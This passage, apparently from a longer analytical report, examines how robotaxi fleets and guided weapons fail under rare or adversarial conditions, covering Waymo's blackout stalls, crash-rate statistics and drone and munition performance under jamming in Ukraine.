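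Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, which add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. At least 63 cars needed someone to retrieve them, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

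### A help desk for 800 cars

A simple queue shows how a help desk that works well every day can fail within an hour. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, each car requests help once per hour of driving, and each request takes a minute to answer. The fleet then makes about 13 requests a minute, which keeps about 13 of the 20 assistants busy. If the requests are independent, standard queueing formulas give about a 94 per cent chance of an immediate answer and an average wait of nine seconds for the rest. The chance that 40 cars need an assistant at the same moment by coincidence is about three in a billion.

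Now the power fails, and every car asks three questions an hour. Questions arrive at 40 a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. The queue does not grow for ever, because a waiting car asks nothing new. Let W be the number of cars standing still. The other 800 − W cars each ask once every 20 minutes, so the queue stops growing when

(800 − W) / 20 = 20

which gives W = 400. Half the fleet is standing still, with 20 cars receiving an answer and 380 in the queue. Each car waits 19 minutes for an answer that takes one minute. About 260 cars are already stationary 20 minutes after the power fails, and about 380 after an hour.

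The company could avoid the queue with 38 or more assistants, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. It could also halve the number of questions, which would be just enough for the original 20 assistants to keep up. Hiring assistants in proportion to the fleet would not shorten the wait, because doubling both the cars and the assistants leaves it at 19 minutes.

Real queues can be worse because cars can block one another. Smith, a law scholar, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures of the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so a car could receive an answer to its request and still be unable to move. Smith suggests that the industry manages such requests poorly when they exceed its capacity, and that it treats each car as independent when it should manage the fleet as one system.

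The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo told the supervisors it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but would not give the ratio of assistants to cars. The confirmation check was itself validated only for certain conditions, including the size of the fleet and of the outage. Waymo exceeded those conditions without changing how each car behaves at a dark traffic light.

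### Blocked crews and a busy hotline

The harm fell mostly on people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another car blocked a fire engine heading to a burning building. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

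Firefighters also had to move a Waymo at the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., before the surge that Waymo dates to 5 p.m. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended service. Suspending rides does not clear the streets, because the cars still have to get past the dark traffic signals to park.

Waymo's hotline for emergency crews failed along with its remote assistance. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, and the mayor finally contacted the company's executives. A smaller failure had occurred on June 8, 2025, when Waymo dealt with the problem only after five calls from dispatchers and a text message from the mayor.

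The city admits that it cannot use its records to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

### Waymo's changes and the Fourth of July

Waymo has since added an internal alert that sounds when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they ask less often. In the queue example, fewer questions would arrive, and the alert would give staff more time before the backlog builds. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a triage system for urgent problems.

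Half a year later, the fleet jammed again for a different reason. On July 4, 2026, as more than 100,000 people left a fireworks show on San Francisco's waterfront, Waymo cars blocked intersections and delayed some people for over three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos were stuck in the show's only parking area. Waymo told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and drained some cars' batteries, and tow trucks had to remove several. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire.

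The blackout mark could not help, because the traffic lights were not the problem. Human drivers were stuck as well, and KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that people questioned the city's crowd control. But a driver whose battery is low can leave early or turn into a side street, and a driver who runs out of charge strands only one car. Waymo's cars were running the same software in the same jam, and their batteries ran down at the same time.

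Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a bill in Congress on company hotlines and training for emergency crews (KQED, *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*).

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California had already tightened its rules by then. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists two time limits:

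- Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can send an electronic message that closes an area to robotaxis, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

Companies must also give crews access to a manual override. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

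The 30-second standard is demanding compared with the 53-minute call, and a company staffed only for ordinary days will break it in the next emergency. The rules set qualifications and training for remote staff, but the DMV's summary includes no minimum number of staff per car.

The company has two minutes to issue its instruction. Cars inside the closed area must then leave, but a car cannot leave if it is hemmed in by traffic, has a flat battery or is waiting for an answer. During the blackout, the city had sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking companies to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo blocked the street anyway, and at 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold.

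Companies must now report vehicle immobilizations too. The California DMV ties that term to manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away. Nearly all of the 1,593 stops in December ended without manual intervention, so the reports may leave out most stops like them. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of all such stops made public. It also wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans, expand them as their fleets grow, and rehearse them with the city.

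### When stopping is safe

The case for stopping is strong in the first seconds after something unexpected happens. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and it gives people time to look. The Cruise car first stopped with the pedestrian trapped beneath it, and it would have done far less harm if it had stayed there. It had very little to gain from pulling over because it was already in the outermost lane. Waymo's cars, by waiting, avoided the risk of entering a dark intersection by mistake.

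The case for staying stopped weakens as the minutes pass. The car's risk of hitting somebody stays near zero, but it causes growing problems for everyone behind it, as it did for the ambulance crew in December. On the Fourth of July the stopped state was not even stable, because the batteries ran down. Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition, despite the name, need not be the least risky option. Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard should add a minimum requirement to the term, which would exclude pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not.

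A better default might therefore depend on the situation and on how long the car has waited. After a possible collision with a person, the car would stay put until somebody had looked at the scene. At a dark traffic signal, it would wait for a limited period for a remote assistant to answer, then take its turn slowly or pull out of the way. The risk is that the car would sometimes go when an assistant would have told it not to. Waymo could estimate this risk by counting how often assistants have told cars not to go. If they almost always said "go", the check added little safety, but Waymo has not published the figure.

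A time limit would also cover a network failure, when no remote assistant can answer. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. The concern in San Francisco is an earthquake, which could cut power and phone service across the whole city, start fires and leave every robotaxi blocking evacuation routes at the same time.

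## What Waymo's safety record shows about rare conditions

No large earthquake has yet struck a city full of robotaxis, so no crash record can show how they would behave in one. Waymo publishes a very long record of ordinary driving, with good results, and cites it in response to much of the criticism of its cars. Simple statistics show how much we can learn from that record about floods, blackouts and conditions that the cars have not met.

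### 271 million miles against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
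|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson process, as the company does, and treat the human rate as exact.

Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, developed the method in two peer-reviewed papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second, from 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it into eleven types of crash. Waymo's crashes come from the reports that it must file with NHTSA, and they count whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates, with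 three adjustments:

- They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.
- They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.
- They raise the number of human injury crashes, because police never hear of an estimated 32 per cent of them.

Without the last adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction is still about 74 per cent, down from 82. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this adjustment.

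Newspapers have attached the phrase "13 times" to different measures. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* applied it to crashes involving pedestrians, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo* (2026) to serious injuries and deaths. The second use matches Waymo's data through December 2025, which showed 35 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 92 per cent reduction. That implies 3 crashes against 38 expected, or about 13 times fewer. By June 2026 the ratio was 3 to 58, which Waymo gives as "20x fewer". (For pedestrian injuries, the June data do happen to give 13 times, with 7 crashes against 93.)

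The ratio rose from 13 to 20 because the fleet drove another 100 million miles while its count of serious crashes stayed at three. One more serious crash would have lowered the ratio to about 14. Waymo also leaves out cases where it has not yet obtained the police report, so the count could rise.

### Outside checks

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read reports of 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised test cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and the rate of injury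 crashes was 81 per cent lower.

Waymo's cars do much better than the human benchmarks in both studies, and this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the benchmarks are so different. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.3. Much of the gap probably comes from the area covered, since IIHS includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo concentrates on the streets its cars use most.

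Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. This explains part of the gap in injury crashes but not the similar gap in airbag deployments, since airbags inflate in an empty car too.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answers this. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That benchmark still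 includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but say that beating it does not make a system "safe".

According to Infobae, Koopman has argued that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams. The crash record, for example, would include Waymo's 1,593 long stops on the day of the San Francisco blackout only if somebody hit one of the cars, and it would not include an ambulance's 40-minute delay.

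### The rule of three

Waymo vehicles had no crashes with a serious injury in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, and Waymo's table therefore shows a reduction of 100 per cent. The true rate cannot be zero, so it is more useful to estimate the highest rate consistent with this record.

Suppose that a car has the same small chance p of a certain failure in every mile. The survival formula for a constant hazard rate then gives exp(−p × n) as its chance of driving n miles without the failure. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

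exp(−p × n) = 0.05

p × n = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

p ≈ 3 / n

If a fleet drives n miles without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is 3/n per mile, because any higher rate would have given less than a 5 per cent chance of that happening. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Waymo had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the upper bound on its rate there is 3 / 67.1, or about 0.045 per million miles. Human drivers there have about 0.15, so the bound implies a reduction of at least 70 per cent. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there. The upper bound for Atlanta is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the record does not show that Waymo is safer there. Average human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

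Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

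Waymo avoided this problem by collecting most of its miles while carrying passengers. At more than 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo reported in March 2026, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But the 275 million estimate assumes no deaths, and Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found one in the federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

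The national death rate is a poor benchmark for city streets, however. In the areas that IIHS studied, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways. If Waymo had one fatal crash in 271 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.7, below the human rate, but with two crashes it would be 2.3, above the human rate. A single crash could therefore change the conclusion, and Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

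More precise claims need far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a fatality rate as low as the human one would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and record 96 deaths, to measure that rate to within 20 per cent. If its true rate were 20 per cent below the human one, it would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference. At 4 million miles a week, those distances would take 42 and 53 years. A large advantage takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, which is why three serious crashes where 58 were expected are already convincing.

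### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers ran into the same problem much earlier. A common target for the most critical flight systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

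Engineers had hoped to avoid this much testing by having separate teams write several programs and building a system that takes a majority vote of their outputs. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing that failures are independent at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

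Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a clean record should lead us to expect. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, then after a failure-free time t, the chance of surviving a further time s is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a type of failure that has never occurred in Waymo's 271 million miles has only an even chance of not occurring in the next 271 million, which the fleet would drive in about 16 months.

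Other evidence, such as an understanding of the physics or a proof that part of a program is correct, can improve on these odds. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such evidence but doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Besides recording its mileage, Waymo checks each software release against its own acceptance criteria in simulation and on the road. It says that the crash record only confirms that process afterwards.

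All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. A single release in August 2025 introduced the school bus fault, so the millions of miles driven before then could not have revealed it.

### An excellent average with one bad storm

The miles also have to be representative. The two-rate formula for driving inside and outside the validated envelope extends to any number of conditions. If the fleet spends a share q of its miles in each condition and has a failure rate λ there, its overall rate is

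λ = q₁ × λ₁ + q₂ × λ₂ + … + q_k × λ_k

A rare condition hardly affects the overall failure rate, even if its own failure rate is very high. The following rates for a fleet are invented to illustrate this.

| Condition | Share of miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads | 92% | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary rain | 7.99% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Flooded roads | 0.01% | 200 | 0.02 |
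| All driving | 100% | | 0.56 |

The average of 0.56 injury crashes per million miles is 85 per cent below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. If human drivers had 20 per million miles on flooded roads, the fleet's crash rate would be ten times theirs in floods but far lower than theirs overall.

If a storm flooded a city where the fleet has 1,000 cars, and each car drove 30 miles before the water drained, those 30,000 miles would produce about six injury crashes in one evening, compared with fewer than one for human drivers. At Waymo's typical mileage per car, the city would normally see one injury crash about every 12 days, so the evening would produce as many as two and a half months of ordinary driving. If the fleet had already driven 271 million miles, the storm would raise its average from 0.56 to 0.58 injury crashes per million miles.

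Even a record with no injury crashes on flooded roads would reveal little about their risk. If 0.01 per cent of the 271 million miles were on flooded roads, that would be about 27,000 miles. With no injury crashes in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 27,000, or about 110 injury crashes per million miles, some 30 times the average human rate on all roads.

Waymo does not publish its mileage by weather, so nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rates by weather. Two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study (3 per cent) happened on wet roads, compared with 5 per cent for human drivers. Without the number of wet miles, these percentages don't show how well the cars drive in the rain. The official estimates of human mileage are also too coarse for a fair comparison, because they are annual averages that do not separate day from night. The data don't cover snow,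 since none of the five areas gets an appreciable amount.

### Estimating conditions nobody has met

The sum includes only the conditions that somebody thought to list. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the total share of unlisted conditions from a log of what has already happened. He credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose that a fleet has logged 20 road blockages. Nine were lines of cones, six were police cars and two were fallen trees. The other three were a flood, a parade and a loose horse, which the fleet met once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next blockage will be of a new type is

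types seen exactly once / total observations = 3 / 20 = 15 per cent

If we remove a line of cones from the log of 20 blockages, the other 19 still include that type, but if we remove the horse, they don't. When we remove each blockage in turn, the removed type is missing from the other 19 in three cases. The next blockage is in much the same position as a removed one, so the chance that its type is new is roughly three in 20.

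Per mile, the estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the miles driven. A big fleet soon encounters most moderately rare events but takes much longer to encounter very rare ones. An event that happens once in 10 million miles will happen to Waymo about every two and a half weeks, and has probably happened about 27 times already. A person who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime has an 8 per cent chance of encountering it. Google's test fleet, Waymo's predecessor, had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, according to Kalra and Paddock, which gave it a 12 per cent chance.

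Suppose there are also 1,000 types of hazard that each occur once in a billion miles (an invented number). After 271 million miles, the fleet would have encountered about 240 of them, including about 207 exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the rate of new types would be 207 / 271, or 0.76 per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would encounter about three new types of hazard every week, each so rare that most drivers never face it.

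This estimate assumes that the surroundings stay the same and that the observations are independent. If the fleet moves to a city with snow, engineers cannot use a log from Phoenix to estimate how many new hazards to expect. Clustered events cause a subtler error. If one storm floods ten streets, the log will contain ten floods, and flooding will look familiar although the fleet has met only one storm. Counting the storm as one observation corrects this. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort events, because a log with only one category for "closed lane" would count a row of cones and a moving line of police cars as the same kind of event.

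A car may safely handle a type of hazard it has never met before, for example by stopping for a horse. The Good-Turing method estimates how often new types of hazard will appear, but showing that the car handles them well requires separate evidence.

### Two readings and the evidence that would decide between them

Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet difficult situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that its crash rate could not be so low if they handled these badly. This argument holds for situations that occur regularly. The safety advantage is also large enough to outweigh some disasters. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so it would take about 140 evenings like the hypothetical storm to cancel the benefit. Anyone choosing between a robotaxi and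 an average driver on an ordinary day has good reason to choose the robotaxi.

The other reading is that a city should plan for the worst evening rather than the average. Hundreds of cars with the same software may fail together that evening, and emergency services would have to cope, yet the failures would barely change a rate per million miles. Crash data also leave out some of the harm, such as a blocked fire engine.

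Both readings can be true of the same fleet. They lead to different predictions about how the cars will handle new or rare conditions, and several kinds of evidence would help test those predictions.

Failures per encounter would be the most useful measure. If Waymo published how many flooded roads, dark traffic signals and closed lanes its cars had met, and how many they had handled wrongly, the rule of three would apply to each condition separately. If the cars had met a thousand flooded roads and wrongly entered none, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 0.3 per cent per flooded road, regardless of their record on dry streets.

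Researchers can already look for clusters of injury crashes, because Waymo publishes the date and place of each one. In the example city, which averages 0.08 injury crashes a day, independent crashes would produce a day with three or more about once in 34 years. Two such days in a year would be strong evidence that the cars fail together. Finding none would favour the view that they fail independently, but only for crashes and only in the weather the fleet had driven in.

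The log of unfamiliar events would also help. If the number of new types per million miles keeps falling, the fleet has fewer left to encounter. If the number jumps whenever Waymo enters a new city, miles driven elsewhere are a poor guide to how its cars will perform there. Waymo's results so far suggest that its ability carries over to new places, since reported injury crashes were at least 65 per cent below the human benchmark in all five areas. But Teoh and colleagues caution that their own results may not apply to future locations. Waymo could test this by publishing a forecast of its crash rate before it starts service in a snowy city and comparing the forecast with the actual rate.

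Most of this evidence depends on mileage data that Waymo reports voluntarily, since American companies do not have to report their driverless mileage nationally. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory reports by month and location, and found that reading crash narratives one by one would be unsustainable as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Monthly mileage reports would not show how the cars behave in a flood unless they separated the miles by weather.

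## Drones and guided weapons under jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, Russia deliberately creates the conditions in which its enemy's weapons fail, by jamming satellite navigation and radio links. Jamming can become more frequent because it works, unlike the floods that robotaxis handle badly. Several American guided weapons were accurate when they first arrived, but some were almost useless within months, although nothing in them had broken. The time to failure that matters for such a weapon runs from its first use until the enemy can counter it effectively.

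### Guided shells and bombs that stopped hitting

In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian military assessments written between autumn 2023 and April 2024. According to them, Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target more than 50 per cent of the time in early 2023, but the rate fell below 10 per cent over the next several months. Ukraine's military attributed the drop to Russian jamming. Ukraine stopped using the shell that year, and the United States stopped supplying it.

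The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one, reached Ukraine in February 2023 and surprised Russia. Within weeks its success rate dropped, and bombs missed by 20 metres to over a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered an improved version in May. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, so the improvement lasted about two months. Even so, the bombs hit more than 60 per cent of the time for much of the year.

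The hit rate of GMLRS guided rockets declined more slowly. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives hit rates from *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute. The figures came from Ukraine's armed forces.

| Weapon | Early hit rate | Later hit rate | Time between |
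|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Over 50% (early 2023) | Under 10% | Several months |
| JDAM bomb kit | Good (February 2023) | Fell, recovered after an update, lowest in July | Weeks |
| GMLRS rocket | Nearly 70% (2022) | About 30% (2023–24), often about 8% (2025) | One to three years |
| GBU-39 small bomb | Nearly 90% (from November 2023) | No decline reported by April 2024 | Unknown |

The rocket figures fit a hit rate that halves roughly every year (70%, 35%, 17%, 9%). They don't isolate the effect of jamming, because rockets that Russian air defences shoot down or that Ukrainian crews aim at the wrong coordinates also count as misses.

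The Excalibur figures are also limited because they rest on what observers saw. According to the assessment, crews fired far fewer shells later on, and many landed unobserved. In a hypothetical case where observers saw only 20 late shells and one hit, the 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate would reach up to about 25 per cent. That is still half the early rate, so even a sample this small would show a decline.

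The cause of the decline is less certain. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Something besides satellite jamming may also have changed, such as the targets crews chose.

Ukraine also had a motive to stress the failures, since it wrote the assessments to get the weapons fixed. But it praised the GBU-39 in the same documents, which suggests they were not written only to complain. The New York Times (2024), which saw one of the reports, describes the same pattern of early success followed by decline. The two newspapers relied on the same Ukrainian research, so their accounts don't independently confirm each other, but two artillery commanders also told The New York Times that the military had stopped using the weapons.

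GLSDB, a ground-launched version of the GBU-39 bomb, did badly in Ukraine, though the GBU-39 had worked well when dropped from aircraft. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that an adapted weapon, which experts took to be GLSDB, "didn't work for multiple reasons". He cited jamming as well as tactical and logistical problems.

American officials dispute that they were slow to respond. A senior defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected Russia to defeat some guided munitions, and that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days. The official gave no examples. Ukrainian officials said they had received no answer about Excalibur. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said many Western companies lacked the urgency of their Russian counterparts.

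### Losses and the length of an adaptation cycle

Drones fail far more often than robotaxis, and their users plan for it. Ukrainian officers told RUSI that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended site, about ten reach it. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that gets through. That can still be a good price for hitting a refinery or a missile factory.

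Short-range drones are cheaper still. According to War on the Rocks, the usual first-person-view type carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, and its pilot flies it into the target while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the frontline "kill zone" to drones. Drones can cause most of the casualties even if most of their attacks fail, as long as enough of them are used.

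In the published cases, countermeasures took effect after anywhere from a few weeks for the JDAM to a year or more for guided rockets. In 2024, Ukrainian officials expected the weapons then working to become much less effective within a year.

Neither side keeps its advantage. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that the block was already weakening Russia's ability to hit distant supply routes and that Russian forces were looking for substitutes. A company's decision about its customers had changed the conditions for Russian units that relied on Starlink, and no drone test would have covered that. By spring, Ukraine's drones had regained the initiative, partly by striking Russian jammers and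 radars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Russian units have adapted in turn by attacking people as well as machines. A RUSI paper published in August 2026 describes how units such as the Rubicon Centre target Ukrainian electronic warfare systems and drone operators, without whom even a working drone is useless.

### Why drones began to steer themselves

A pilot who flies a drone by video needs a radio link all the way to the target, and jamming can break it. Onboard guidance removes that need for the last part of the flight. The operator picks a target on the screen, and software on the drone keeps it in view and steers towards it without further instructions. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts this last part at 100 to 1,000 metres. At an illustrative speed of 25 metres per second, the drone could fly without the link for the final 4 to 40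 seconds.

The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Hitting a target would then take about 1.3 drones instead of five to ten. Bondar calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the improvement would be seven- to eightfold.

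The figures should be read with some care. Bondar notes that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces may expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. A near miss can be enough against soldiers in the open but may do little to a tank. A drone also has to get close enough for its software to take over, and onboard guidance doesn't protect it from gunfire on the way.

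The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described both armies as adding machine learning and limited AI to new drones while still working towards fully AI-powered ones. In 2025, the machine-learned software handled only specific tasks, such as navigating without GPS, recognising images and guiding the final approach. The high success rate therefore applies to the end of an attack on a target that a person has usually chosen, and does not show how well a drone would choose targets by itself.

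Onboard guidance also depends on a learned model that recognises targets from the camera image. Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own footage from the front (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to CSIS, the software's recognition range grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in optimal conditions. A developer who tested only in optimal conditions could therefore have overstated the average combat range by a factor of two.

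Onboard guidance makes drones less vulnerable to a lost link, but it depends on recognizing targets through the camera. The enemy keeps changing how it hides and disguises its equipment, deliberately creating inputs outside the distribution the models were trained on. The models therefore need a constant supply of new data from the field.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Russian V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, which Ukrainian intelligence says can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal.

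Manufacturers tend to stress the human role in attacks. The chief executive of Anduril, an American arms company, said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack with its Altius drone, although the company describes systems that can carry out a whole mission by themselves. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, disputes claims that its drone attacked people autonomously in Libya. Heavy jamming makes the human role harder to keep, because an operator who has lost the link to a drone cannot approve its attack. Commanders must then either give up the attack or let the drone carry it out without human approval.

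### Why an opponent is not like weather

A fleet's record in the rain is useful because next year's rain will mostly resemble this year's, but an enemy can change a weapon's conditions at any time. If a shell has hit half its targets, shots are independent, and conditions stay the same, the chance of ten or fewer hits in the next 100 shots is less than one in 10^16. Excalibur's hit rate fell about that far within months. The calculation is correct, but it didn't apply because Russian forces had changed the conditions.

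The two-rate formula from the start shows where the opponent acts. Suppose a weapon hits 60 per cent of its targets without jamming and 8 per cent with it, and that 2 per cent of test shots meet jamming. (All of these numbers are invented.) The average hit rate is

0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 8% ≈ 59%

If the enemy then jams 90 per cent of shots, the average becomes

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 8% ≈ 13%

The weapon's hit rates with and without jamming have not changed. The climate determines how often a robotaxi encounters floods, but the enemy determines how often a weapon is jammed and has every reason to jam it as often as possible.

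The enemy also has more reason to counter a weapon the better it works. An army has a limited number of engineers and jammers, and it gains most by using them against whatever is hurting it most. A weapon with a good early record may therefore have a shorter useful life than a mediocre one, which can keep performing at the same level for years.

This makes the GBU-39's result of nearly 90 per cent hard to interpret. The assessment attributes it to the bomb's small size, which makes it harder to detect and intercept. But Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023 and had finished the assessments by April 2024, so the record covers five months at most. Excalibur also had good results at first. A longer record under heavy use would help show whether the GBU-39 resists countermeasures or Russian engineers had not yet worked on countering it.

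Unlike testing on a range, testing in combat gives the enemy information with every shot. Russian engineers may learn enough from a few early shots to counter a weapon before it is available in large numbers. An army that waits until it has a large stock benefits more from surprise but discovers the weapon's faults later.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

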